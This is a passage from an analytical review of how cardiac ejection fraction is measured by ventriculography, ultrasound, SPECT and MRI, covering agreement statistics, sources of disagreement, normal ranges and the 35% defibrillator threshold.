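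Using patient outcomes to judge between the two methods can also introduce a bias that no one notices. If doctors saw only the ventriculograms, they would treat the patients with low readings and not the others. Good treatment would then save some of the treated patients, and ventriculography would appear to have raised false alarms about them.

Another test can serve as the umpire, and the correlations that Li and colleagues report are enough for a rough attempt. They found 0.886 between MRI and ultrasound, 0.779 between MRI and ventriculography, and 0.764 between ultrasound and ventriculography. If the three methods make unrelated errors, the correlation between any two is the product of their separate correlations with the true value. For MRI this gives

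r² = (0.886 × 0.779) ÷ 0.764 = 0.90

and so a correlation with the truth of about 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.93 for ultrasound and 0.82 for ventriculography. No method has been given the judge's place here, and ventriculography still comes out worst. The weak point is the assumption about errors. The patients had their MRI and ultrasound scans without a catheter in the heart or a large injection of dye, so these two methods may agree partly because they measured the heart in a similar state. And since these are correlations, they contain no information about bias.

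In the study of 36 patients, different readers of the same ventriculograms also agreed less well than readers of any other method. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.58 for ventriculography and above 0.8 for the other methods. The disagreement shows that some ventriculogram readings were wrong, whether or not MRI is accurate.

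There is still no official procedure for replacing a reference standard. In August 2026, White, Langendam and colleagues reported in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* that they had screened 5,396 publications and found 13 that described a method for establishing a new standard. Seven discussed methodology and six dealt with particular conditions. Five of those six combined several tests into a composite standard instead of replacing one test with another. From the 13, the researchers derived a sequence of steps: define what the standard is for, show that the present one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether a change would improve patients' care. They recommend developing formal guidance.

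### How far MRI followed these rules

Cardiologists had shown that ventriculography was imperfect long before MRI was available, notably in patients whose ventricles had become asymmetric. Candidate replacements could also be tested against a known value, because ejection fraction is a ratio of two physical volumes. An investigator can build an object with known volumes and see which method comes closest, so MRI did not need another method as a reference to show that it could measure a volume. Such a test may be impossible for a diagnosis. According to the BMJ, most diagnoses are shorthand for similar diseases with similar outcomes, and a new test may first have to be validated by how well it predicts those outcomes.

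The evidence for the last step is thin. None of the comparisons with ventriculography described above followed patients to see which method better predicted their outcomes. Maceira, Prasad and colleagues (2006) already called MRI a gold standard in *Normalized Left Ventricular Systolic and Diastolic Function*. Outcome evidence came later, and it compared MRI with ultrasound. In *Clinical outcomes after primary prevention defibrillator implantation are better predicted*, Champ-Rigot, Gay and colleagues (2020) compared their results with those of two similar studies, the earlier from 2013.

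Champ-Rigot and colleagues looked back at 173 patients in Caen, France, who had both MRI and ultrasound scans before doctors implanted a defibrillator, a device that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm. Over about four years, 66 of them either died or needed treatment from the device. Patients with an ejection fraction below 22% by MRI had 2.2 times the other patients' rate of these events (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.7). For patients below 26% by ultrasound, the rate was 1.6 times as high (1.0 to 2.6). These results slightly favour MRI, but the two intervals overlap a great deal. The investigators also chose both cut-offs using the same data they tested them on, which tends to make any cut-off look better than it is.

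Glasziou and colleagues would examine the 17 patients whose MRI and ultrasound results fell on opposite sides of 35%, the usual limit for implanting a defibrillator. Eleven were at or below the limit only by MRI. Two of them died, and the defibrillator intervened for three. Six were at or below it only by ultrasound. Two of them died, and the defibrillator intervened for none. These outcomes were a fairer umpire than most, because all 17 patients had received a defibrillator. But Champ-Rigot and colleagues say the group was far too small to support a conclusion.

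They also summarise the two earlier studies. Rijnierse and colleagues selected patients by MRI and found that those with a low reading only on MRI needed the device less often than those with low readings on both tests. Rayatzadeh and colleagues selected patients by ultrasound and found that those with a low reading only on ultrasound never needed it. Neither study can show which test is better, because each included only one kind of disagreement. Patients with two low readings are likely to be sicker than patients with one, whichever test gave it, so each result appears to count against the test that gave the only low reading. A fair trial would compare patients with a low reading only on MRI to patients with a low reading only on ultrasound, as the Caen study did with its 17 patients.

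MRI became the reference because it measured volumes accurately and repeatably. Evidence that patients did better when doctors relied on it played almost no part. Accuracy and repeatability seem to be good enough reasons to use MRI for measuring volumes, but they do not justify a particular treatment threshold on the MRI scale. Champ-Rigot and colleagues call for further studies to find that threshold, which they expect to be below 35%.

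### Radionuclide imaging and ultrasound

Radionuclide imaging came between ventriculography and MRI. It had already removed the need to assume a shape, and in the 1992 phantom it too was significantly more accurate than the X-ray method. It was still in regular use at the end of the decade. At the Royal Brompton clinic, 40% of the patients had had a radionuclide scan within a month of their MRI scan, and 34% had had an ultrasound examination. Bellenger and colleagues thought the repeated doses of radiation were hard to justify, especially for research. They timed ten examinations of each kind from preparation to result. Radionuclide scans took 61 minutes, MRI 42 and ultrasound 23. Ten patients who had all three liked MRI best, partly because it involved no injection and no pressure from an ultrasound probe.

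Ultrasound nevertheless remained the everyday method. In the Caen study, only 173 of the 534 patients who received a defibrillator as a precaution had undergone both scans, and Champ-Rigot and colleagues say that MRI was not easy to arrange, particularly for people referred from other hospitals. *Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* adds that MRI is unsuitable for patients who already have a defibrillator and for most of those with a pacemaker. The same review also cites studies in which 31% to 38% of patients had ultrasound pictures too poor to calculate an ejection fraction by the recommended method.

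The review concludes from such difficulties that there is no gold standard, and that doctors should choose a method according to the patient, the equipment they have and the need for later scans. This is sensible advice about choosing a scan, but a weaker argument against having a reference standard, because it relies on the fact that every method makes errors. A reference standard only needs to make smaller errors than the methods checked against it, and the phantom results suggest that MRI does. MRI can serve as the reference even though few hospitals can offer it to everyone, provided that enough patients have both an MRI and the scan being checked.

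### Changes within MRI

Cardiac MRI was still changing as it became the gold standard. A pulse sequence is the programmed pattern of radio pulses and magnetic fields that produces the picture. Bellenger and colleagues used one called gradient echo, in which slow-moving blood gives a weak signal. Blood close to the wall can then look like muscle, and a reader may draw the edge of the chamber too far in. A newer sequence, steady-state free precession, shows a much sharper boundary. Zemrak, Pintard and colleagues (2015), in *Quantification of the relationship between two cardiac magnetic resonance techniques*, note that it gives larger volumes for the left ventricle and a lower ejection fraction. One would expect this if readers had been missing a similar amount of blood in the full and the contracted chamber, because the volume ejected would stay the same but be a smaller share of the full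 chamber's volume.

The old normal ranges no longer applied, although patients' hearts had not changed. Maceira and colleagues established new ranges by scanning 120 healthy people, ten men and ten women from each decade of age between 20 and 80. What counts as normal depends on the person. For example, a filled volume of 200 ml is within the range for a man in his twenties (126 to 208 ml) but above it for a man in his seventies (105 to 187 ml).

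Hospitals changed sequences at different times. *Age and gender specific normal values of left ventricular mass* gave separate ranges for gradient echo because some centres still had to use it at times. A formula for converting results between the two sequences would have helped, but the relationship might differ between makes of scanner. Chi, Johnson and colleagues (2009) set out to measure it for each manufacturer in *Quantification of vendor-specific relationships between fast gradient echo and steady-state free precession*, a bridging study within a single modality. Six years later, *Normal values for cardiovascular magnetic resonance in adults and children* still gave different normal ranges for the two sequences and reported that nobody had yet published any for scanners with the stronger 3-tesla magnets.

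Tracing rules also differ. Maceira and colleagues counted the papillary muscles, the small muscles that anchor the mitral valve, as part of the wall, while Champ-Rigot and colleagues counted them as part of the cavity. A choice like this moves an ejection fraction by about two points. *Reference ranges ("normal values") for cardiovascular magnetic resonance (CMR)* (2020) therefore lists the papillary rule beside the pulse sequence for each study it draws on, and a reader has to match both to tell whether a patient's result is normal. Most of these studies come from one hospital each, and in *Comprehensive reference ranges for cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Farrant, Black and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is time to move on from single-centre data.

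## Why ejection fractions from different methods are not interchangeable

Hospitals check their methods against MRI but measure most patients by ultrasound, so doctors often have to treat the two readings as interchangeable. In *Comparison of left ventricular ejection fraction and volumes in heart failure*, Bellenger, Burgess and colleagues (2000) tested several methods on patients with chronic heart failure. The average ejection fraction was 30% by MRI and 31% by two-dimensional ultrasound, but the limits of agreement between the two methods were 44 points apart. Radionuclide ventriculography gave an average of 24%, further from the MRI average, but its limits of agreement with MRI were narrower, at 31 points apart.

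Suppose a doctor wants to predict the MRI result from one of these readings. If ultrasound gives 31%, subtracting one point corrects it to 30%, and the MRI result could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 52%. If a radionuclide scan gives 24%, adding six points also corrects it to 30%, but the plausible range is narrower, about 15% to 45%. The radionuclide scan therefore predicts the MRI result better, although its raw number is further off. Adding six points to every radionuclide reading removes the bias, provided the bias is about the same in all patients, but it doesn't reduce the scatter.

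Wood, Choy and colleagues (2013), in *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction and Volumes*, review a study that compared ultrasound with MRI in 55 patients. Ordinary ultrasound read 0.8 points above MRI on average, with limits of agreement from −20.0 to +21.6. With an injected contrast agent, which makes the blood show up better, the average difference rose to 4.6 points but the limits narrowed to −12.4 and +21.6. Wood and colleagues describe the first result as good agreement, which is true only of the average. The contrast scan was more informative for an individual patient once the doctor had subtracted the average difference.

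### The STICH comparison

STICH, a trial of bypass surgery for people with coronary disease and heart failure, produced a much larger set of readings. Between 2002 and 2007, 127 hospitals in 26 countries enrolled patients whose ejection fraction was 35% or less by whichever method the hospital used. A different central laboratory then analysed each kind of scan, without seeing the results from the other kinds. Pellikka, She and colleagues (2018) used readings from 2,032 of the patients in *Variability in Ejection Fraction Measured By Echocardiography, Gated Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography*. Many of these patients had only one kind of scan, so each comparison covers fewer people.

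| Methods compared | Patients | Bias (first minus second) | Average gap, ignoring sign | Correlation | Width of limits | Pairs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and SPECT | 385 | +2.2 | 5.9 | 0.601 | 28.3 | 54% |
| SPECT and MRI | 134 | +0.8 | 5.9 | 0.660 | 30.4 | 49% |
| Ultrasound and MRI | 204 | +2.5 | 7.3 | 0.493 | 35.3 | 43% |

The widths Pellikka and colleagues report are the whole distance from the lower limit to the upper one, so 35.3 means plus or minus 17.7 points around the average difference. Ultrasound could plausibly read anything from 15 points below MRI to 20 points above. For a patient with an ultrasound reading of 30%, which is close to the average in this trial, MRI could show anything from 10% to 45%. A heart at 10% is barely pumping, while one at 45% would have counted as mildly impaired under the British Society of Echocardiography's 2015 guidance.

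Correcting the bias would hardly help this patient. A width of 35.3 implies a standard deviation of 9 points. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on 2.5, about 41% of the pairs should fall within five points of each other, close to the observed 43%. Subtracting 2.5 from every ultrasound reading would raise the expected share only from 41% to 42%.

We can't attribute the whole gap to ultrasound. The three-way calculation that favoured MRI in the data from Li and colleagues ranks SPECT first here. From the three correlations in the table, it estimates a correlation with the true value of 0.90 for SPECT, 0.74 for MRI and 0.67 for ultrasound. This is poor evidence that SPECT is the best method, because the three pairs of methods involve different sets of patients and chance could account for SPECT's lead over MRI. But a good part of the scatter could well come from the MRI readings,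 even though a specialist laboratory made them.

### Other explanations for the gap

Every patient in STICH had a low ejection fraction by at least one reading, and a narrow range depresses a correlation. If two methods have unrelated errors of the same size, the correlation between them is

r = t² ÷ (t² + e²)

where t is the standard deviation of the patients' true values and e that of each method's errors. A standard deviation of 9 points for the differences corresponds to an e of 6.4. If t is 6.3, the correlation is 0.49, as in STICH. If t is 15, as it might be in a mixture of healthy and sick people, the correlation is 0.85, with exactly the same instruments and the same errors. Pellikka and colleagues acknowledge that a broader group might have given better correlations.

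A later study, *Interchangeability in Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction Measured by Echocardiography and Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance* (Clark, Ionescu and colleagues, 2023), included patients with normal hearts. It used the routine reports of 767 outpatients at four London hospitals. About half had a normal ejection fraction by ultrasound, and only 52 were severely impaired. The correlation with MRI rose to 0.75, but the limits of agreement were still 31.5 points apart. The narrow range of ejection fractions in STICH therefore explains much of its low correlation but very little of the width of its limits of agreement.

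Changes in the heart between scans do not seem to explain the differences. The median delay between ultrasound and MRI in STICH was two days. The average gap was 7.3 points across all pairs, 7.2 for pairs within three days and 8.6 for the 33 same-day pairs. In 444 patients who had both scans within three weeks, Wong, Piehler and colleagues (2013, *Effectiveness of late gadolinium enhancement to improve outcomes prediction in patients referred*) also found that the differences did not vary with the number of days between scans. The two methods had almost no bias relative to each other, yet they put 23% of the patients in different categories (below 30%, 30% to 50%, or higher), and the scatter was greatest between 30% and 50%. Nearly all the ultrasound readings were estimated by eye in steps of five points, but the differences were much larger than one step.

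These results make slow changes an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out changes within hours, because scans on the same day are not simultaneous.

Poor pictures explain little of the gap either. When Pellikka and colleagues kept only scans of good or excellent quality, the average gap was still 7.3 points. This test was weak because it removed only 20 of the 204 pairs, but it shows that the methods disagreed even when the pictures were good. Failed ultrasounds were also not the main reason doctors sent patients for MRI, since 37% of patients with excellent ultrasound pictures had an MRI scan, compared with 16% of those with borderline ones.

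Differences between the people reading the scans account for more of the disagreement. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* (Reyes-Toledo, David-Pardo and colleagues, 2026), two cardiologists in Bogotá independently traced the same ultrasound images. Their limits of agreement ran from −7.3 to +9.6 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3. The standard deviation between MRI readers at the Royal Brompton clinic was 3.5, based on ten patients. Both numbers include the errors of two readers, so dividing by √2 gives the error of one, about 3.0 points for ultrasound and 2.5 for MRI. Comparing one ultrasound reader with one MRI reader would therefore give a standard deviation of 3.9 and limits about 15 points apart. If readers in STICH were similar, tracing alone would produce limits less than half as wide as those Pellikka and colleagues found.

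A comparison of MRI with CT supports this for volumes. In *Observer-Related Versus Cross-Modality Variability in Ventricular Quantification*, Licu, Țolescu-Dobra and colleagues (2026) analysed both kinds of scan with the same software, slice thickness and tracing rules. For the filled volume of the left ventricle in 18 patients, the standard deviation of the differences between CT and MRI was 30 ml. Between two readers of the same scan, it was 5 ml for CT and 4 ml for MRI. For ejection fraction, the scatter between methods was about 1.3 times that between readers, but seven patients were too few to show whether it was really larger. The volume scans were up to 13 months apart and mostly of children and teenagers, so some hearts may have changed between scans. But in the full group of 54 patients, whose scans were up to almost three years apart, using only the scans closest in time did not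 narrow the limits of agreement.

The Bogotá study looks much more favourable to ultrasound than STICH does. In 63 people, 20 of them healthy, who had ultrasound and MRI scans within 72 hours of each other, the average ejection fractions differed by 0.6 points and the correlation was 0.93. Reyes-Toledo and colleagues call this excellent agreement. Some of that agreement is probably real, since certified staff at one centre made the scans and the investigators selected patients whose images were good enough to measure. But wide variation between patients also raises a correlation, and a quarter of the group had ejection fractions of 27% or below while a quarter had 62% or above. If the standard deviation was 18 points, a correlation of 0.93 would still leave limits of agreement about 26 points apart. That is narrower than in STICH, but too wide to use the two readings interchangeably for a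 patient near a threshold.

### Where the differences come from

A hypothetical ventricle that holds 150 ml when full and 90 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 40%. Several factors can change the measured value, and they affect the methods differently.

The first difference between the methods is how they account for the ventricle's shape. Two-dimensional ultrasound calculates volume from a stack of disks that are assumed to be ellipses, so dead wall outside both views can cause an error, as it can with an X-ray film. If this error lowers the measured contracted volume by 10 ml, the calculated ejection fraction becomes 47%. An ultrasound plane that misses the tip of the ventricle causes a different error by making the chamber look shorter than it is. Damaged walls were common in STICH, where an average of 56% of the front wall did not move or bulged outwards in the patients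 who had MRI.

The shape assumption may not be the main problem, because three-dimensional ultrasound largely avoids it and still disagrees with MRI in ordinary practice. *Accuracy of Ejection Fraction Measurements* (2000), a commentary on a study by Chuang and colleagues, reports that ultrasound and MRI gave virtually identical results when both measured the whole volume. But in a multicentre study of 92 patients that Wood and colleagues review, three-dimensional ultrasound read three points below MRI on average, with limits of agreement 22 points either side. It also underestimated volumes, which the investigators attributed to centres with little experience of the technique. Among the 74 patients in London for whom Clark and colleagues had three-dimensional scans, the bias was smaller than with two views and no longer statistically significant, but the correlation with MRI rose only from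 0.75 to 0.78. SPECT doesn't assume a shape either, and its limits of agreement with MRI in STICH were 30 points apart.

Next, a reader draws the border of the ventricle. Ultrasound often blurs the ridges inside the ventricle, called trabeculations, into the wall, so the reader draws the line along the tips of the ridges and leaves out the blood between them. Contrast agent flows into these spaces, which is probably why it brings ultrasound volumes closer to those from MRI. In the 55 patients described above, ordinary ultrasound measured the full ventricle as 72 ml smaller than MRI did, and contrast reduced the difference to 42 ml.

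Errors of this size can leave the ejection fraction unchanged, as a wrong magnification on an X-ray film does, if they change both volumes by the same proportion. If the line cuts the invented ventricle's full volume from 150 to 125 ml and its contracted volume from 90 to 75 ml, the ejection fraction is still 40%. This helps to explain the result from Bogotá, where ultrasound volumes were on average 44 ml smaller than MRI volumes for the full chamber and 26 ml smaller for the contracted one, but the average ejection fraction was nearly the same. But if the line cuts 20 ml from the contracted ventricle instead of 15, the ejection fraction rises to 44%.

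Readers also have to decide whether to count the papillary muscles, which sit inside the chamber, as part of the blood volume. These muscles keep almost the same volume throughout the beat, so leaving them out takes about the same amount from both volumes. If they occupy 10 ml in the invented ventricle, the volumes fall to 140 and 80 ml and the ejection fraction rises from 40% to 43%. In *Assessment of prognostic LV parameters with CMR in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, leaving out the papillary muscles raised the average ejection fraction from 57.9% to 60.3% in one group of 27 patients with an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

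Excluding the trabeculations as well can make a much greater difference. *Quantification of mitral regurgitation in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy using aortic and pulmonary flow data* measures the same MRI scans both ways. In 15 people without the disease, the median ejection fraction was 64% when all this muscle was counted as blood and 73% when it was excluded. In 143 patients with the disease, the figures were 64% and 77%. Chuang, Gona and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of left ventricular trabeculations and papillary muscles*, note that readers usually count trabeculations as part of the cavity because they are hard to trace by hand, although they are not blood. *Comparative Study of 2D-Cine and 3D-wh Volumetry* reviews studies of the rule for papillary muscles, most of which found that it affected ejection fraction only slightly, except in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. That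 seems compatible with the larger changes above, since the finding concerns the papillary muscles and not the trabeculations. A tracing rule mainly creates a bias, but it also creates some scatter because its effect depends on how much muscle a patient has.

The methods also measure different heartbeats. The ultrasound laboratory in STICH averaged three beats, or up to five if the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. MRI usually assembles each slice from several beats, while SPECT adds up counts from hundreds. This matters little when the heartbeat is steady. In atrial fibrillation, the invented ventricle might fill to only 130 ml after a short pause and contract to 86 ml, an ejection fraction of 34%. After a long pause, it might fill to 165 ml and contract to 92 ml, an ejection fraction of 44%. About one STICH patient in eight had atrial fibrillation or the related atrial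 flutter. Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between ultrasound and MRI in patients with irregular rhythms, but they had few such patients and compared medians, which can match even when individual readings differ widely.

Finally, the heart itself may pump differently from one scan to the next. Ejection fraction depends on how much blood returns to the heart and on the pressure it has to pump against, which doctors together call loading. If the patient's blood pressure is higher during the second scan and the invented ventricle leaves 10 ml more blood behind, its ejection fraction is 33% instead of 40%, and both readings are correct. Drugs, fluids, anxiety and holding one's breath can all affect loading, and Pellikka and colleagues had no record of patients' blood pressure or changes in treatment between scans.

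In ventriculography, the catheter and the dye add a further disturbance. In *Comparison of techniques for the measurement of left ventricular function following cardiac transplantation*, Bellenger, Marcus and colleagues (2002) compared methods in heart-transplant patients and found especially poor agreement with ventriculography. Donor hearts are usually healthy, so widespread scarring seems a less likely explanation for the poor agreement than it would be in STICH.

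None of these causes has to be very large. For example, five independent sources of difference with standard deviations of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3 points would combine to nearly 9, the figure in STICH. I made up those five numbers, and the studies above don't give enough information to estimate the real ones. To do that, investigators would have to scan the same patients repeatedly with each method, have several people read every scan, and record blood pressure and heart rate each time.

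### Separate normal ranges

If methods give systematically high or low readings, one remedy is to compare each reading with those of healthy people measured the same way. The lower limits of normal that Wood and colleagues collected show how much the methods can differ.

| Method | People studied | Lower limit, men | Lower limit, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radionuclide ventriculography | 1,200 | 45% | 45% |
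| Three-dimensional ultrasound | 166 | 49% | 49% |
| Two-dimensional ultrasound | 510 | 55% | 55% |
| MRI, steady-state free precession | 60 | 55% | 54% |
| MRI, gradient echo | 60 | 57% | 58% |
| Gated SPECT, first program | 140 | 51% | 58% |
| Gated SPECT, second program | 140 | 57% | 52% |

A reading of 50% is normal by radionuclide ventriculography and low by two-dimensional ultrasound. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second and kept its 45% limit would miss people with mild disease. The table also shows that such limits are uncertain. Both SPECT rows come from one study, but the limit is higher for women with the first program and higher for men with the second, which differences between the sexes can't explain.

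Using a separate normal range for each method makes groups comparable. If each lower limit is two standard deviations below the healthy average, about 2.5% of healthy people will fall below it whichever method the hospital uses, but they won't be the same people. If two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5 among healthy people, only about one in five of those below the first method's limit will also be below the second's.

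Clark and colleagues tried separate ranges for ultrasound and MRI on their 767 patients. When they applied the same British categories (normal, mildly, moderately and severely impaired) to both methods, 64.4% of patients fell in the same category on both. With a set of European categories designed for MRI, agreement fell to 59.8%. Part of this fall arose because the MRI set has an extra category for unusually high readings, and the 18 patients in it whose ultrasound was normal were counted as disagreements. Counting them as agreements gives 62.2%, which is still below 64.4%.

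The separate categories probably failed because the bias was not constant. The median ultrasound reading was 6 points below MRI in patients with normal hearts but 1.5 points above it in those with severe impairment. Yet the limits for moderate and severe impairment were about five points lower on the MRI scale, as if MRI read lower by that much in these patients. Of the 52 patients in the severe category by ultrasound, 22 fell into a milder category by MRI under the shared limits, and 32 did under the MRI-specific limits.

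The change in bias may partly result from how investigators group patients. If they group them by MRI reading, the highest group will include people whose MRI happened to read too high, and ultrasound will seem low by comparison. The reverse happens in the lowest group. Still, a bias that depends on the level of function would help explain why ultrasound read higher than MRI in STICH and lower in London. Clark and colleagues also suggest different rules for the papillary muscles as a reason. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that a correction from one study will suit its own patients.

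Each method can predict outcomes for groups of patients on its own scale. Over an average of five years, 966 of the STICH patients died. With every method, a reading five points higher was associated with a death rate 11% to 17% lower. Pellikka and colleagues could not tell which method predicted deaths best, because different patients had different scans.

They recommend using a single modality to follow one patient over time. Reyes-Toledo and colleagues estimate that, in their laboratory, a change of about seven points between ultrasound readings is more than the normal difference between two readers of the same scan. If a patient has ultrasound first and MRI later, the change must be much larger to be meaningful. By the STICH limits, switching methods could by itself produce an apparent fall of 20 points or a rise of 15.

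## A treatment threshold set on older methods: implantable defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator is a small device placed under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. It monitors every beat. If the ventricles start to race, it can deliver a burst of small electrical pulses to restore a normal rhythm, and it gives a shock if the pulses fail or the rhythm is chaotic. In Caen, doctors programmed it to deliver pulses first at rates above 170 beats a minute and to go straight to shocks above 214.

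Many people receive a defibrillator before they have ever had such a rhythm, so doctors have to predict who will need one. The device also does some harm. Champ-Rigot and colleagues report that 23 of the 173 patients in Caen had complications, including seven infections, and that seven received pulses or shocks they didn't need. According to the review *Feasibility and Role of Cardiac Magnetic Resonance*, the current recommendation depends on how severe the patient's symptoms are and whether the ejection fraction is below 35%. Other guidelines put the limit at 35% or less. In *Potential clinical impact of cardiovascular magnetic resonance assessment of ejection fraction*, Joshi, Connelly and colleagues (2012) pointed out that guidelines gave a limit without specifying how to measure the ejection fraction.

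### The trials behind the number

*Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction* (Moss, Zareba and colleagues, 2002) reports the MADIT-II trial, which enrolled 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack and had an ejection fraction of 30% or less. Patients were randomly assigned to a defibrillator or to drug treatment alone. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the patients with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of the others. Doctors could establish eligibility by X-ray angiography (that is, ventriculography), radionuclide scanning or ultrasound, but not by MRI.

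*Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (2005) reports the trial behind the 35% limit, the Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure Trial (SCD-HeFT). Its 2,521 patients had heart failure from any cause and an ejection fraction of 35% or less. After a median follow-up of almost four years, 29% of patients on placebo had died, compared with 22% of those with a defibrillator, which lowered the death rate by 23%. A third group took amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and did no better than the placebo group. The median ejection fraction in the trial was 25%, so half the patients were at least ten points below the limit. In MADIT-II the average was 23%. Both trials are therefore better evidence about very weak hearts than about hearts near the threshold.

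The SCD-HeFT investigators let hospitals choose the method. *Ejection fraction assessment and survival*, a later analysis of the same patients, reports that 58% qualified by ultrasound, 24% by radionuclide imaging and 17% by X-ray ventriculography. Their average readings were 23.8%, 25.1% and 21.9%, respectively. Survival did not differ significantly by method, although the X-ray patients appeared to live longest despite having the lowest readings. The radionuclide patients' death rate was 25% higher than theirs, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 62% higher. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also be that the X-ray readings ran low or that doctors sent a different kind of patient for a catheter examination.

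Whether the defibrillator worked equally well in each group matters more for the threshold. Smith, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Imaging modality for left ventricular ejection fraction estimation*, found that the defibrillator lowered the death rate by 21% in patients who had qualified by ultrasound and by 28% in those who had qualified by radionuclide imaging, with no sign of a real difference between the two. They left out patients who had qualified by X-ray, but the numbers for that group can be found by subtracting the paper's counts from the trial's totals. Of the 153 X-ray patients on placebo, 38 died (25%), and of the 137 with a defibrillator, 22 died (16%). This result is weak on its own because it rests on only 60 deaths, but it is in the same direction as the other two.

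The 35% rule seems to have worked with a mixture of three older methods. That is some reason to expect it to work with MRI too, but every patient in SCD-HeFT qualified by one of those three methods, so the trial has no data on people whom only MRI would have selected.

### Patients who change sides

Several studies have counted how many patients fall on opposite sides of 35% when doctors measure them twice.

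| Study | MRI compared with | Patients | Low only by MRI | Low only by the other method | Total on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues | Ultrasound | 152 | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| STICH | Ultrasound | 377 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| STICH | SPECT | 134 | 7% | 11% | 19% |
| 2018 study of defibrillator candidates | Radionuclide ventriculography | 124 | – | – | 21% |

The first row comes from *Assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction in patients eligible for ICD therapy* (de Haan, de Boer and colleagues, 2014), an Amsterdam study of patients referred for a defibrillator or a related device. Of these, 105 qualified by ultrasound and 129 by MRI, or 23% more. The average ejection fraction was 31.5% by ultrasound and 24.9% by MRI.

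This bias arose because ultrasound missed about 70 ml of blood in both the full and the contracted ventricle. The amount ejected was therefore nearly the same by both methods (64 and 66 ml), but this was divided by a filled volume of 213 ml for ultrasound and 283 ml for MRI. In *Magnetic Resonance Assessment of Ejection Fraction Versus Echocardiography for Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation Eligibility*, Schiau, Leucuța and colleagues (2021) studied patients with heart disease from causes other than blocked coronary arteries. They also found that ultrasound erred in both directions but mostly understated the need for a device.

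Two methods can put a patient on opposite sides of the 35% threshold even when their averages are almost the same. *Cardiac MRI and radionuclide ventriculography for measurement of left ventricular ejection fraction* (2018) reported averages of 32% and 33%, with limits of agreement from −12.1 to +11.4 points, and 26 of the 124 patients were reclassified. Some reclassification is unavoidable with any method. If readings follow a bell curve, the agreement between two readers of the same MRI scans in this study implies that they would put about 9% of the patients on opposite sides of 35%.

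The same thing happened in STICH before anyone compared methods. The local hospitals, which mostly used ultrasound, had measured every patient's ejection fraction at 35% or less. Pellikka and colleagues report that when the central laboratory measured the ultrasound images, 20% of the patients were above 35%. Selection explains part of this, because a hospital that enrols only people with low readings will enrol some whose readings were too low by chance. Pellikka and colleagues conclude that an ejection fraction cut-off should not be the sole basis for a decision.

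The number of patients a hospital would reclassify depends mainly on how many have readings near the threshold. According to Champ-Rigot and colleagues, Joshi's group found that an ultrasound reading within five points of a threshold predicted a change of category.

### Whether the trials apply to the extra patients

Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) explain when a new test needs its own treatment trials. If it detects the same patients as the old test but is safer or cheaper, the existing trials still apply, and showing that it is accurate is enough. If it also detects patients the old test missed, those trials may not show whether treatment helps these additional patients, because they did not include people like them.

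In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues identify two assumptions that a doctor makes in applying the old trials to the additional patients. The first is that the treatment reduces their risk by a similar proportion, and the second is that their risk is high enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If a defibrillator prevents 23% of deaths, it saves about seven people in every hundred in a group where 30% would otherwise die within five years. In a group where only 10% would die, it saves two or three, but just as many people get infections and unnecessary shocks.

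In Amsterdam, the extra patients were the 33 whose reading was low only by MRI. MADIT-II gives some support to the first assumption, since the benefit was similar in patients with an ejection fraction of 25% or less and in those between 25% and 30%. But these 33 patients had ultrasound readings above 35%, which is above the range of either trial.

A more recent trial tested defibrillators in patients with ejection fractions above 35%. The American College of Cardiology's *REFINE-ICD* (2025) describes 597 heart-attack survivors with ejection fractions of 36% to 50% and two warning signs on the electrocardiogram, randomly assigned to a defibrillator with drugs or to drugs alone. The European Society of Cardiology reports that over an average of 5.7 years, 24.5% of patients with the device died, compared with 21.3% of those without it. The hazard ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval from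 0.77 to 1.50, so the data are only just compatible with a benefit as large as the one in SCD-HeFT (0.77). Nearly half the deaths were not cardiac, and sudden cardiac death, which the device is meant to prevent, killed only 2.6% of patients with a defibrillator and 3.8% of the others.

This is a reason not to assume that the 33 patients would benefit, but it isn't conclusive, because the investigators did not select people with low MRI readings. Such people are probably sicker than most of those between 36% and 50%.

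### The case that the threshold was always rough

One could object that all this takes the 35% threshold too seriously, since nobody has shown that defibrillators stop helping patients above it. *Predicting sudden cardiac death in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, a review, reports that the five-year risk of sudden death is only 1.7 times as high in patients with an ejection fraction below 35% as in those above it. Joseph Selvanayagam, a cardiologist at Flinders University, says in Cardiac Rhythm News' *ESC 2026* (2026) that most sudden cardiac deaths occur in people whose ejection fraction is only mildly or moderately reduced, and who don't qualify for a defibrillator.

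*Cardiac magnetic resonance outperforms echocardiography to predict subsequent implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* cites pooled figures for how well ejection fraction predicts dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack. A low ejection fraction correctly identifies 59% of the patients who will have a dangerous rhythm and wrongly identifies 22% of those who won't. If 50 of 1,000 patients will have a dangerous rhythm, doctors who rely on ejection fraction will implant about 240 defibrillators, about 30 of them in those 50 patients. Across five major trials, only 18% of patients with a defibrillator received treatment from it during follow-up.

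This predictor is so crude that choosing the wrong scanner may add little to the errors doctors already make. One argument for MRI is that a reading with less random error ought to predict better. When two people measured the same patients in Amsterdam, the standard deviation of their differences was 6.7 points for ultrasound and 3.5 for MRI.

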